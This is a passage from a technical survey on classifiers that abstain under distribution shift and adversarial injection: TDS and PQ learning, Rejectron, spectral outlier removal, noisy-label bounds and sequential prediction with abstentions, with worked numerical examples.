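This method fails if the boundary may be far from the origin. Suppose all of a million training inputs have label 0. We can then be more than 99% confident that the boundary is at least 4.4 standard deviations from the origin, but it could lie in any direction, so the uncertain region is everything beyond that distance. In 100 dimensions, a typical input is about 10 standard deviations from the origin, so this region contains practically all inputs.

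The learner can still predict 0 everywhere if it can show that few test inputs lie far out in any single direction. It checks this with moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as x₁² or x₁x₂³. If the test inputs have the same second moments as the Gaussian, their average squared distance from the origin along any direction is 1, so at most 1/4.4², or 5.2%, can lie more than 4.4 out in that direction. If the fourth moments also match, the average fourth power is 3, and the limit falls to 3/4.4⁴, or 0.8%. Matching the sixth moments as well lowers it to 0.2%. These limits hold for every direction, including the target's direction, which the learner doesn't know.

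If the 300 strange inputs all lie 10 standard deviations out in one direction, the average squared value in that direction is about 4 instead of 1, and the learner refuses.

Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods. If both labels are common enough in the training data, their learner estimates the boundary and counts uncertain test inputs. Otherwise, it checks moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε), so the running time is d^O(log 1/ε). In 100 dimensions, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four and 1.7 billion up to degree six.

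Moments also work for richer classes, if the target f lies between two low-degree polynomials at every input and the average squared difference between those polynomials on P is small. The learner fits a polynomial p to the training labels and predicts its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is nearly the same on the test inputs as on P. This keeps p close to the lower polynomial on the test inputs, and the lower polynomial close to the upper one. Since f lies between the two everywhere, p is close to f, even on inputs unlike any in the training data.

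For intersections of k half-spaces, this takes d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) time, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. With ε = 1%, the exponent is on the order of 10,000 or more, so this is far too slow to use in practice.

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) reduces this to (dk/ε)^O(k) + d(k/ε)^O(k²) when all the boundaries pass through the origin. The learner first uses the labels to find the few directions that matter. It then lists a limited number of candidate intersections that fit the training data and checks whether any two disagree on many test inputs. If no two do, it can return any of them. Rejectron also searches for disagreements, but here the list of candidates is short enough to check without ERM.

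The result assumes that labels are clean and that each label makes up at least a fraction ε of the training data. Klivans and colleagues prove that without the second assumption, statistical-query algorithms need an exponent of order log(1/ε), up to smaller factors, even for a single half-space. In their hard case, Q is Gaussian in every direction but one, where it matches the Gaussian's low moments but still puts a noticeable share of inputs far from the center. They prove a similar lower bound for intersections of two half-spaces whose boundaries need not pass through the origin, even when both labels are common.

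Some classes are much harder to learn with this kind of certificate than without it. For convex sets with Gaussian inputs, ordinary learning takes about 2^√d time for a fixed error, while every TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to networks that predict a number. If the training inputs are bounded and no low-degree polynomial gets most of its average size from rare inputs, the method learns networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units in polynomial time. The running time grows quickly with depth, and the method needs some limit on the size of the test labels. It too accepts or refuses the whole test set.

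### Accepting a small or harmless shift

A moment test can refuse a batch because of a single input. An adversary who controls one of 10,000 inputs can place it 1,000 standard deviations from the mean in some direction, which raises the average squared value in that direction from 1 to about 101.

One remedy is to test only what could affect h. For intersections of half-spaces and Gaussian training inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) describe a learner that checks whether too many test inputs lie near the boundary of h. It accepts any test distribution that is neither too spread out in any direction nor too concentrated in any thin slab, even one that looks nothing like a Gaussian. The check takes polynomial time and needs only h and the unlabelled test inputs, so a hospital could run it on a model that someone else trained.

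Goel and colleagues instead remove the problematic inputs. Their method, spectral outlier removal, takes the test inputs, ordinary inputs from P, a degree k and a number α between 0 and 1.

1. From the ordinary inputs, estimate the average square under P of every polynomial of degree at most k. The averages of products of pairs of monomials are enough to do this for all polynomials at once.
2. Reject extreme inputs, where some polynomial with an average square of at most 1 under P has a square above a very high cutoff.
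3. Among the polynomials with an average square of at most 1 under P, find the polynomial p with the largest average square on the remaining test inputs. This is an eigenvalue problem, hence "spectral".
4. If this average is at most about 50/α, stop.
5. Otherwise, find the lowest threshold above which p(x)² is at least 10/α times as common among the remaining test inputs as among ordinary ones. Reject every input above it and go back to step 3.

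Let k = 1 and α = 0.1, and suppose 3% of the test inputs lie 200 standard deviations out along one axis in 100 dimensions. The polynomial p is then essentially the coordinate along this axis. Its average square on the test inputs is about 1,200, above the limit of 500. If we ignore sampling error, step 5 sets the threshold at about 3.6 standard deviations. This rejects all the strange inputs and about 0.03% of ordinary ones. If 60% of the test inputs were strange, the threshold would be about 2.75 standard deviations, and the method would reject 0.6% of ordinary inputs.

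Strange inputs only 10 standard deviations out would pass this check, because they raise the average square only to about 4. They stand out at higher degrees. At k = 3, some polynomial has an average square of about 4,700 over the strange and ordinary inputs together.

A suitable threshold always exists in step 5. The average of p(x)² is the area under the curve that plots the share of inputs with p(x)² above each threshold. If, at every threshold, this share were less than 10/α times as large for test inputs as for ordinary ones, the test inputs' average would be below 10/α too, and the algorithm would have stopped.

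The method copes with any fraction of outliers because each rejected region contains at least 10/α times as large a share of the test inputs as of P. The test inputs removed in all the rounds can't add up to more than 100%, so the ordinary inputs removed in step 5 can't exceed about α/10. Earlier methods of this kind assumed a limit on the fraction of outliers. Including the allowances for sampling error, Goel and colleagues prove that

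rej(P) ≤ α · TV(P, Q) + ε/2.

With α = 10% and ε = 1%, this is 0.8% for a 3% shift and 10.5% even if P and Q do not overlap.

However, a polynomial's average square on the accepted test inputs can be up to 200/α times its average square on P. The sandwiching polynomials must therefore be correspondingly closer together on P, which requires a higher degree and more time than a moment test does.

### Running times for both kinds of refusal

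Outlier removal gave the first PQ learners for general half-spaces whose running time isn't exponential in some power of d. These learners assume Gaussian training inputs. If the training labels determine the boundary well enough, the learner rejects the region where plausible half-spaces disagree. If nearly all the training labels are the same, it removes outliers and predicts that label on the rest. Goel and colleagues say their results for clean labels also hold in the transductive version.

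The table compares the running times of TDS learners and PQ learners. The training inputs are Gaussian except in the last row, where they are uniformly random strings of d bits. The PQ times use ε for both the error and the rejection rate.

| Class | Labels | TDS learning | PQ learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces through the origin | clean | polynomial in d and 1/ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
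| All half-spaces | clean | d^O(log 1/ε) | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All half-spaces | noisy | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of k half-spaces | noisy | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) | d^Õ(k⁶/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | noisy | d^O(log(s/ε)) | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

Any PQ learner gives a TDS learner that tolerates some shift. The TDS learner counts the test inputs that the PQ learner rejects, refuses the whole test set if there are too many, and otherwise uses h to label every input. To accept every shift of up to θ, it must allow a rejection rate of rej(P) + θ, and h may be wrong on all the rejected inputs. In the 3% example, if err(Q), rej(P) and the allowance for sampling are each 1%, the total error can reach 6%.

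Goel and colleagues also give a direct TDS learner for noisy labels. Apart from the error due to noise, its error is at most 2θ + ε, or 7% for the same shift and ε = 1%. Some error from the shift is unavoidable. In the example with men of 170 and 180 pounds, a learner that must accept the batch may be wrong on all the strange inputs, which make up 3% of the batch.

### Why the two models are equally hard without assumptions

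In their 2026 paper, Klivans and colleagues prove that deciding once whether to refuse a whole test set is no easier, up to polynomial factors, than deciding for each input, if the learner has to work for every training distribution. They prove this by turning any such TDS learner into a PQ learner.

If A accepts, the PQ learner can use A's classifier without abstaining. If A refuses, its refusal must reflect some difference between P and Q. Suppose A uses m test inputs. Start with m inputs from P, which A almost always accepts, and replace them one at a time with inputs from Q. For a suitable training sample, the probability that A accepts falls by at least 0.3 percentage points over all m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.3/m percentage points. We fix the other m − 1 inputs, put a new input in this position and run A. A's decision is then weak evidence of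 whether the new input came from P or Q.

With m = 10,000, the difference is only about 0.00003 percentage points, so the learner has to combine many such tests. Ordinary boosting would repeatedly reweight the inputs and run A again. But if A accepted a reweighted test set, its classifier might be inaccurate on the original test set, and boosting would have no new test to continue with.

Klivans and colleagues therefore use a branching program, a network of tests in which each result determines where an input goes next. Inputs from P tend to drift to one side and inputs from Q to the other. Each point in the program corresponds to a region of the input space, and the learner runs A on the inputs that reach it. This divides the input space into three kinds of region:

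- where A accepts, the learner uses the classifier that A returns for that region;
- where there are many inputs from Q but very few from P, it abstains;
- where there are many inputs from P but very few from Q, it predicts 1.

The classifier abstains on few ordinary inputs, and its rule of predicting 1 where Q is rare causes few errors on Q. That rule could mislabel many ordinary inputs, but errors on P don't count under the PQ definition.

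The reduction is efficient only in theory, because the number of levels in the program grows as m² log(1/ε). With m = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the program has at least 460 million levels.

For arbitrary P, the DNF obstacle to PQ learning also applies to TDS learning of half-spaces. TDS learning of half-spaces is also at least as hard as learning intersections of about 1/ε half-spaces, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm even for intersections of two. A gap between the training inputs and the boundary doesn't remove the obstacle. The fast algorithms above therefore need their assumptions about P, even though the learner may refuse a whole test set.

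The reduction doesn't convert those fast algorithms into PQ learners either, because it runs A on the part of P that falls in each region, and a Gaussian restricted to a region is no longer Gaussian.

### Asking for labels before the test

Klivans and colleagues avoid the obstacle for half-spaces in another way. Before receiving the test inputs, their learner can query the correct label of any input it constructs. With these membership queries, it PQ-learns half-spaces in polynomial time for any P and Q.

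For half-spaces through the origin, the learner queries random Gaussian points and multiplies each by its label, +1 or −1. The average of these products is approximately perpendicular to the boundary. If all inputs are scaled to length 1, the learner can then label with certainty any input far enough from the estimated boundary.

Under an arbitrary P, nearly all inputs may lie close to the boundary. The learner therefore applies a Forster transform, a change of coordinates that spreads out the training inputs so that a reasonable share of them lies far from the boundary. It learns to label these, sets them aside, and repeats on the rest until at most a fraction ε/2 of the training inputs remains. It then applies the same transforms to each test input and abstains if none of them makes the label certain.

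With high probability, this learner makes no errors on the inputs it answers, so it satisfies Rivest and Sloan's requirement. Hopkins and colleagues' lower bounds for that model don't apply, because those bounds assume queries are restricted to a ball of bounded radius.

The constants are very large. With 100 dimensions and ε and δ both at 1%, the stated algorithm makes about 1.5 billion queries per round and may need more than 2,000 rounds. It also needs a source of correct labels for arbitrary points. A slow simulation or an exact rule may be able to provide them, but a radiologist can't label a scan made of random numbers.

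### Choosing between per-input and whole-batch refusal

Whole-batch refusal suits a decision that a developer makes once for an entire population, such as whether a model trained in one hospital can be used in another. If the test refuses, the second hospital can keep its old procedure or collect its own labels. If the test accepts, the certificate covers every patient, and the error rate among answers equals the error rate among all inputs because the model answers every input.

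Refusing a whole test set is a poor fit for a platform whose users include attackers. If the platform stops classifying whenever a batch fails the test, anyone who can add enough strange inputs can block classification for everyone. With plain moment matching, one input may be enough. A learner that abstains on individual inputs still classifies most of the ordinary ones.

Refusing whole batches can still distribute rejections unevenly. Goel and colleagues warn that refusing entire distributions can be unfair when those distributions overlap heavily with minority groups.

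A developer with a PQ learner can use both kinds of refusal. The system rejects individual inputs as usual, but refuses the whole batch if the rejection rate exceeds a chosen limit. With a 5% limit, the system would still answer the batch with 3% strange inputs, because rejecting all of them and 1% of the ordinary inputs gives a rejection rate just under 4%.

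## Checking the assumptions: noisy labels, changed labels and real neural networks

Most of the guarantees so far assume that some classifier in C labels everything correctly, that the training labels contain no mistakes, that the labelling rule stays the same in testing, and that ERM always finds the best classifier. A neural network trained on human-labelled images is unlikely to meet all four assumptions.

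### Noisy labels

Goldwasser and colleagues also study a setting they call semi-agnostic. Labels may be wrong in any way, as long as a single classifier f in C disagrees with at most a fraction η of the training labels and at most a fraction η of the test labels. The learner is given η but not f.

Error and rejection provably can't both be small in this setting. For a certain class of VC dimension 1, every learner has some case where the expected sum of its error rate on the test distribution and its rejection rate on the training distribution is at least √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

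For η = 2%, the proof's example has ten rare inputs that each make up 1% of the training distribution and one common input that makes up the other 90%. All the training labels are 0. The test inputs are spread evenly over the ten rare ones, and one of these, chosen at random, has label 1 in testing. The classifier that assigns 1 only to this input is right on all the test data and wrong on 1% of the training data, so it meets the condition.

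The learner can't tell which rare input has changed. If it rejects a rare input, it gives up 1% of ordinary inputs. If it predicts 0 there, it has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong on a tenth of the test data, which adds 1% to the expected error rate. Predicting 1 is worse. The sum is therefore at least 10% whatever the learner does, and more data wouldn't help. (The formula gives half of this because it allows for rounding at other values of η.)

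If P and Q were the same, ordinary learning could get close to a 2% error rate without abstaining. Because the lower bound grows with the square root of η, even a little noise raises it substantially. To bring the bound down to 1%, η must be at most 0.08%.

In this example, a large training sample contains all ten rare inputs with label 0. Standard Rejectron searches only among classifiers that agree with h on every training input, which excludes f. It therefore accepts all ten inputs and misclassifies a tenth of the test data.

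The remedy is to make fewer copies of the training inputs in the artificial dataset. Instead of n + 1 copies, each training input gets a much smaller weight Λ. Rejectron then looks for the classifier c with the highest score, where the score is

(share of test inputs that are in S and on which c and h disagree) − Λ · (share of training inputs on which c and h disagree),

and stops when no score exceeds ε. In the example, a classifier that assigns 1 to a single rare input has a score of 10% − Λ · 1%. With Λ = 7 and ε = 1%, the score is 3%, so Rejectron rejects the rare inputs one by one. It makes no errors and gives up 10% of ordinary inputs. With Λ = 9 or more, it would accept them all.

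The weight limits rejections because each round must remove at least Λ times as large a share of the test inputs as of the training inputs. All the rounds together can't remove more than 100% of the test inputs, so they remove at most 1/Λ of the training inputs. To bound the errors, note that h and f each disagree with at most a fraction η of the training labels, and so with each other on at most 2η of the training inputs. When the algorithm stops, the score of f is at most ε, so the error rate on the test inputs is at most

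ε + 2Λη + η.

In the transductive version, the rejection rate on real test inputs is at most 2/Λ plus a sampling term. Setting Λ = 1/√η balances this bound with the error bound. For η = 2%, Λ is about 7, the error bound is 30% plus ε, and the rejection bound is 28% plus the sampling term. With d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 10%, the totals are about 40% for error and 39% for rejection. The PQ version is even weaker, with bounds of 44% and 80% before sampling terms.

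These bounds grow as √η, like the lower bound, so only the constants can be improved. But at 2% noise, the constants make the guarantee nearly useless. The agnostic bound by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, described in the second section, is better, limiting errors to about 21% plus ε with a permitted rejection rate of 21%.

A developer can partly check for noise. If ERM makes training errors, the labels are noisy or C is too simple, but a rich class may fit wrong labels without any errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, recommend collecting several labels for the same input to estimate how often people disagree. Repeated labels won't reveal a mistake that all the labellers make, or show whether f fits the test labels, which nobody has collected.

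### Random mistakes

The lower bound relies on a rare input whose training label is always wrong. In the Massart noise model, f is in C and is always correct, but the training label of each input x is wrong with probability η(x), which is at most η and below 1/2. The correct label is therefore always more likely, so a learner can identify it with enough data.

Goldwasser and colleagues handle Massart noise in three steps.

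1. Run ERM on N noisy training examples to get a first classifier.
2. Use this classifier to relabel n further training inputs.
3. Run standard Rejectron on the relabelled inputs.

With high probability, all n new labels are correct, so the PQ guarantee is almost the same as for clean labels. The problem is the size of N, which is of order

d · n² / (δ² · (1 − 2η)²).

The first classifier must be right on all n inputs, so its error rate can be only about δ/(2n). The number of examples used in the proof, N, grows as the inverse square of this error rate. With d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 5% and η = 2%, N is about 43 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

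Having more people label each input is far cheaper, if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each label is wrong with a probability of 2%, and nine people label each of the 100,000 inputs, for a total of 900,000 labels. If the majority decides each label, all 100,000 resulting labels are correct with a probability of about 96%.

### When the labelling rule changes

The theorems for clean labels don't cover a change in f. Suppose a platform trains an image filter, and a new law then bans another kind of image that makes up 2% of ordinary uploads. If people keep uploading the same images, P and Q are identical, so nothing triggers Rejectron to abstain. The filter passes all the newly banned images, and the rejection rate stays the same.

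The developer can't detect this change from unlabelled images. They have to label some images again under the current law, but these can be ordinary images from the training data. A random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one newly banned image.

The noise-tolerant version of Rejectron provides some protection, because the semi-agnostic model allows training and test labels to differ. Suppose an attacker sends only newly banned images and C contains the new rule. The new rule disagrees with h on every test input but only 2% of training inputs, so with Λ = 7 its score is 86%. With ε = 1%, Rejectron can't stop until it has rejected at least 85% of the attacker's images. Standard Rejectron would exclude the new rule because it contradicts h on some training images.

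### Added training examples

Correctly labelled training inputs from an adversary do no harm if the learner raises the number of copies, as mentioned in an earlier section. But very few wrong labels are enough to cause trouble.

In the earlier run on intervals, an adversary packed 300 of the 1,000 test inputs into one gap between training inputs, and Rejectron rejected them because the limit was 100. Suppose the adversary also adds three training inputs labelled 0 to this gap, dividing the packed inputs into four groups of 75. Any interval that fits the training labels now contains at most 75 packed inputs, so Rejectron accepts all 300. If the target is an interval around all of them, the error rate is 30% instead of the permitted 10%. The training data shows no sign of this, because h still fits every label.

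A smaller weight helps here too. Three wrong labels are about 0.3% of the training data, so a weight of 1/√η is about 18. The interval around all 300 inputs then has a score of about 25%, and Rejectron rejects it. The noise-tolerant version's error bound is about 21% here, and it holds even if an adversary chose which labels were wrong.

### Neural networks

For large networks, VC bounds are usually too loose to guarantee anything. The smallest image network in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments has about 550,000 weights. If its VC dimension equalled that number, it would take about 3.6 billion labelled images to bring both of Rejectron's transductive bounds down to 10%. CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training images.

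Exact ERM isn't available either. Rabanser and Papernot point out that the usual training methods, which improve a network in small steps, rarely reach the lowest possible training error. As with the practical substitutes for reliable learners, a poor search can make Rejectron stop too early and accept inputs on which h is wrong, and the low rejection rate would then look like a good result.

Detectron, the disagreement test by Ginsberg and colleagues, has the same weakness. The absence of an alarm proves little, even though an alarm is evidence of a harmful shift. Detectron can work with ten test inputs, which is useful when a new scanner affects every image but less useful against rare attacks. If 1% of the traffic is adversarial, ten random inputs will include no adversarial ones about 90% of the time.

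### Confidence scores under natural shift

Many networks with a reject option answer when a confidence score, such as the highest probability the network assigns to any label, exceeds a threshold. They don't search for disagreements. If the developer sets the threshold in advance, an adversary can repeatedly submit a single input that the network confidently mislabels, as in the experiment with handwritten letters.

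Rabanser and Papernot tested confidence-based abstention without an adversary. They compared each classifier with an ideal ranking, which accepts all of the classifier's correct answers before any wrong ones. With this ranking, a classifier that is right on 90% of inputs could answer 90% of them without errors, or 95% with 94.7% accuracy. The gap between the ideal and actual accuracy measures how badly the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

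One of their tests used CIFAR-10C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images, including blur, fog, snow and pixelation, at five levels of severity. They pooled all 15 kinds at each level. Another test used Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. They averaged their results over five training runs.

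The gap grew as the shift became more severe. The networks' confidence scores became worse at separating correct predictions from mistakes, so abstaining no longer removed mostly hard inputs. This is a serious problem for developers who rely on these scores, because they need them most when the shift is severe.

Rabanser and Papernot saw the same trend when they sheared, rotated and moved an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. This test is weaker evidence about covariate shift because the labels moved with the points. The same position could therefore have a different correct label in testing, which amounts to a change in f.

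Better calibration doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated network is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. But if adjusting the confidence scores keeps the inputs in the same order, a network that answers only the most confident 80% still answers the same inputs. The most common adjustment is temperature scaling. In tests on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, it improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the inputs.

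Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that whoever trains a network can also manipulate its confidence scores to hide errors or deny service while the model stays accurate. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of an institution that abstains on people it would rather not serve. They recommend reporting results separately for sensitive groups.

### What a developer can verify

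The rejection rate on P is easy to check, even if every assumption above fails. If the selective classifier rejects 100 of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the true rate is between about 0.8% and 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The developer must not have used these inputs to train h or choose S, and they must still resemble ordinary traffic, which a sample from last year may not.

Checking the error rate on Q requires test labels. Rejectron bounds its errors without test labels, but the bound relies on the assumptions being checked, so it can't be used to test them.

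If people may label some of the test inputs, the developer can draw a random sample after fixing S and count the wrong answers. If a sample of 300 inputs, including any the classifier rejected, contains no wrong answers, then err(Q) is below 1% with 95% confidence. This holds for any network and any training method. The developer in the second section, who needed an error rate of at most 0.05%, would have to draw about 6,000 inputs and find no wrong answers. An attacker can change tactics at any time, so the developer has to draw a new sample for each batch. The developer can't use this check on private messages that no employee may open.

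## Predicting on a stream into which an adversary inserts inputs

The learners described so far receive a whole batch of test inputs before they decide where to abstain. But a self-driving car, for example, has to react to each road sign before it sees the next one. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies learners that receive inputs one at a time and find out the correct label after every round.

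### The injection model

Before the first round, an adversary picks a clean distribution P and a target f from the class C. Each of the T rounds has four steps.

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input.
2. If so, it chooses any x in X. If not, nature draws x from P.
3. The learner sees x and predicts 0, predicts 1 or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label f(x), but never finds out whether x was clean or injected.

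In step 1, the adversary doesn't yet know what nature would draw. It may inject any number of inputs, even one in every round, but it can't falsify their labels.

The learner has to keep both mistakes and clean abstentions low. A mistake is a wrong prediction in any round, and a clean abstention is an abstention on a clean input. Abstaining on an injected input counts as neither, just as it never counted as a false rejection in the batch guarantee. A later section covers the practical drawbacks of such abstentions.

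Unlike a batch learner, this learner starts without a clean training set. It learns only from earlier rounds, and the adversary may have inserted many of the inputs in those rounds. As Goel and colleagues point out, an injected input can be an attack on testing when it arrives and on training afterwards.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct label arrives every time. A computer can guess which way a program will branch and start work on that branch early. If it abstains, it waits until it has evaluated the condition, which reveals the right branch. A wrong guess wastes work. Waiting gives up a speedup, which matters for an ordinary program but not for an attacker's.

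### Between random and adversarial sequences

One example is the class of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, which has VC dimension 1. The target labels an input 1 if it is at least some unknown number a, and 0 otherwise. After a few rounds, the learner knows that a lies between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest input labelled 1.

If all the inputs are clean, a learner that always answers makes only about log T mistakes, because the gap shrinks quickly. But if an adversary picks the threshold a at random and submits the midpoint of the gap in every round, any answer is wrong half the time, so the learner makes about 500,000 mistakes in a million rounds. The most mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that always answers is, up to a constant factor, the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is infinite for thresholds.

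A learner that abstains inside the gap makes no mistakes and abstains on few clean inputs. Among the first n clean inputs, only the largest one labeled 0 and the smallest one labeled 1 can lie in the gap left by the other n − 1. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to be the latest, so the nth clean input falls in the gap with probability at most 2/n. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap. Over a million rounds, the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is therefore less than 29. The adversary can decide when clean inputs arrive but not what they are, so the argument holds even if it reacts to everything the learner does.

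Older models of abstention on adversarial sequences count every abstention. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) forbids wrong predictions and limits the number of times the learner may answer "I don't know". *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) also allows k mistakes, which reduces the worst-case number of abstentions for a class of N classifiers from N − 1 to at most (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)). With a million possible thresholds, allowing one mistake reduces this number from 999,999 to at most 2,000. With infinitely many thresholds, neither model gives a limit. The injection model does because it doesn't count abstentions on inputs the adversary inserted.

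### Learning from mistakes

As the first section showed, abstaining wherever consistent classifiers disagree doesn't work for intervals, because a short positive interval could lie in any gap between inputs with label 0.

In a stream, the learner can predict 0 in such a gap. If it is wrong, the correct label reveals where the interval is, and after that only its two ends are uncertain. In the earlier batch example, an adversary could put 300 test inputs into one gap and make a careless learner err on all of them. Here the learner errs on the first and does not repeat the mistake on the other 299. The attack that repeats a single mistake thousands of times fails for the same reason.

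So a learner should predict when a mistake would teach it a lot, and otherwise abstain. To decide, it needs a measure of how much uncertainty a label would remove.

### A known clean distribution

A version space V shatters a set of inputs if its classifiers can label the set in every possible way. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh inputs from P. Then ρ₁(V) is the probability that classifiers in V disagree on a clean input, and ρ_k(V) is 0 for every k above the VC dimension d.

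Suppose the classifiers are intervals, P is uniform, and the learner has seen 1,000 clean inputs, all with label 0. Then ρ₁ is 100%, because any new input could lie inside a short interval. But V shatters two inputs only if they fall into the same gap between clean inputs, so ρ₂ is about 0.2%. Rivest and Sloan's learner abstains almost everywhere because it considers only single inputs.

Goel and colleagues assume the learner knows P and can compute every ρ_k. V₀ and V₁ denote the sets of classifiers in V that label the current input x as 0 and 1, respectively. Their learner starts at level k = d and does the following in each round.

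1. If ρ_k(V₀) and ρ_k(V₁) are both at least 60% of ρ_k(V), abstain.
2. Otherwise, predict the label that leaves the larger ρ_k.
3. Remove the classifiers that contradict the correct label. If ρ_k(V) is now at most T^(−k), move down to level k − 1.

Below level 1, the learner answers only when all the remaining classifiers agree.

Each mistake at level k leaves the version space with the smaller ρ_k, so ρ_k falls to less than 60% of its previous value. With T = 1,000,000, this can happen about 27 × k times before the learner leaves level k. For d = 10, that allows roughly 1,500 mistakes over the ten levels, and in general the number grows as d² log T.

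Clean abstentions are rare for a different reason. Take k other inputs. If V₀ and V₁ both shatter them, then V shatters the larger set that also includes x. Therefore

ρ_k(V₀) + ρ_k(V₁) ≤ ρ_k(V) + Pr[ V shatters x together with k fresh clean inputs ].

The learner abstains only if the left side is at least 1.2·ρ_k(V), so the last probability must be at least 0.2·ρ_k(V). When x comes from P, that probability averages ρ_(k+1)(V). By Markov's inequality, the learner then abstains with probability at most 5·ρ_(k+1)(V)/ρ_k(V). The learner enters level k only when ρ_(k+1) is at most T^(−k−1) and leaves it once ρ_k is at most T^(−k), so the probability of abstaining is at most 5/T. Goel and colleagues bound the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs, over all levels, by 6d, which is 60 for d = 10.

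### One potential for all levels

Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow linearly with d. Their learner gets a fresh allowance of mistakes at each level, and adding up the d allowances produces the square. Blanchard and colleagues prove the conjecture by combining all the levels into a single quantity, the weighted potential

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

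where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The learner computes Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁). It abstains if both are more than three quarters of Θ(V), and otherwise predicts the label with the larger value.

If the prediction is wrong, the correct label leaves the version space with the smaller potential. So every mistake reduces Θ to at most three quarters of its previous value. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, and it never falls below 1 because f always remains in V. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

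d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

With β = T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, the potential starts at no more than about 10^60. Reducing it by a quarter 480 times brings it down to about 1, so the learner makes at most about 480 mistakes.

For clean abstentions, we multiply the inequality above by β^k and add it up over all k. An abstention now requires the extra terms on the right to add up to more than Θ(V)/2. For a clean x, their average is

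ρ₁(V) + β·ρ₂(V) + … + β^(d−1)·ρ_d(V),

which is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality again, the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, it makes at most 2T/β expected clean abstentions, which is 2 when β = T.

The table shows the trade-off for T = 1,000,000 and d = 10.

| β | Most mistakes | Most expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
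| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 640 | 0.02 |

The limit on mistakes covers the whole stream and holds for every sequence, however many inputs the adversary injects. With β = T, making the stream ten times as long raises the limit by only about 80, whereas a batch learner with a fixed error rate could make ten times as many mistakes. An adversary may still succeed with each of its first 480 injections, which matters if a single success is serious.

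But the learner must know P extremely well. For d = 10, even a shattering probability of 10^(−60) noticeably affects the potential. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* notes that estimating the required quantities directly would take a number of samples exponential in d.

A learner that doesn't know P exactly can instead use a stock of clean inputs collected before any attack. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, analyse such a learner against an adversary that doesn't react to what happens. For d = 10, a million rounds and a precision of 1%, their theorem requires about 3.3 billion clean inputs and still allows the learner to abstain on 18% of the rounds.

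### Why an unknown clean distribution costs so much

A learner that doesn't know P can't tell from the stream which inputs to treat as ordinary. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* proves that not knowing P makes the problem much harder, even for d = 1.

The proof uses a tree in which every node has at least √T children. Each classifier assigns label 1 to the nodes on one path down from the root and 0 to all the others. For T = 1,000,000 rounds, the adversary picks a hidden path and divides the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from 1,000 children of the current node on the path, and exactly one of those children is on the path. The adversary chooses one block at random to be clean and injects the inputs in all the others.

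The learner can't tell which block is clean. If it abstains, the input is clean with probability 1/1,000. If it predicts 0 before the child with label 1 has appeared, it is wrong with probability about 1/1,000. A mistake doesn't help in later blocks, because those contain new nodes. Whatever the learner does, the expected total of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs is on the order of √T, or 1,000.

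A learner that knew P would recognize the clean block. It could predict 0 on that block until it saw the label 1, and abstain everywhere else. It would then make at most one mistake and never abstain on a clean input.

### Learners that don't know the clean distribution

Goel and colleagues had already found learners for the special cases of classes with d = 1 and axis-parallel rectangles. Their rectangle learner keeps the smallest rectangle that contains every input labelled 1 so far. When a new input with an uncertain label falls outside this rectangle, the learner counts the earlier inputs that lie between the rectangle and the new input in at least one coordinate. If there are enough of them, it predicts 0, and otherwise it abstains.

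If the prediction is wrong, the rectangle grows past all the inputs that the learner counted. In the plane, it can grow past each input at most twice, once per coordinate, which limits the number of mistakes. Over a million rounds, the guarantee is at most about 5,300 mistakes and 10,600 expected abstentions on clean inputs.

In February 2026, two papers extended these results. Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. Because the clean rounds are unknown, their algorithm creates one learner for every small enough set of rounds. Each learner treats the inputs from its set as a clean sample and uses them to estimate the shattering probabilities. At least one of these sets is in fact clean. A voting scheme combines the learners and performs not much worse than the best of them.

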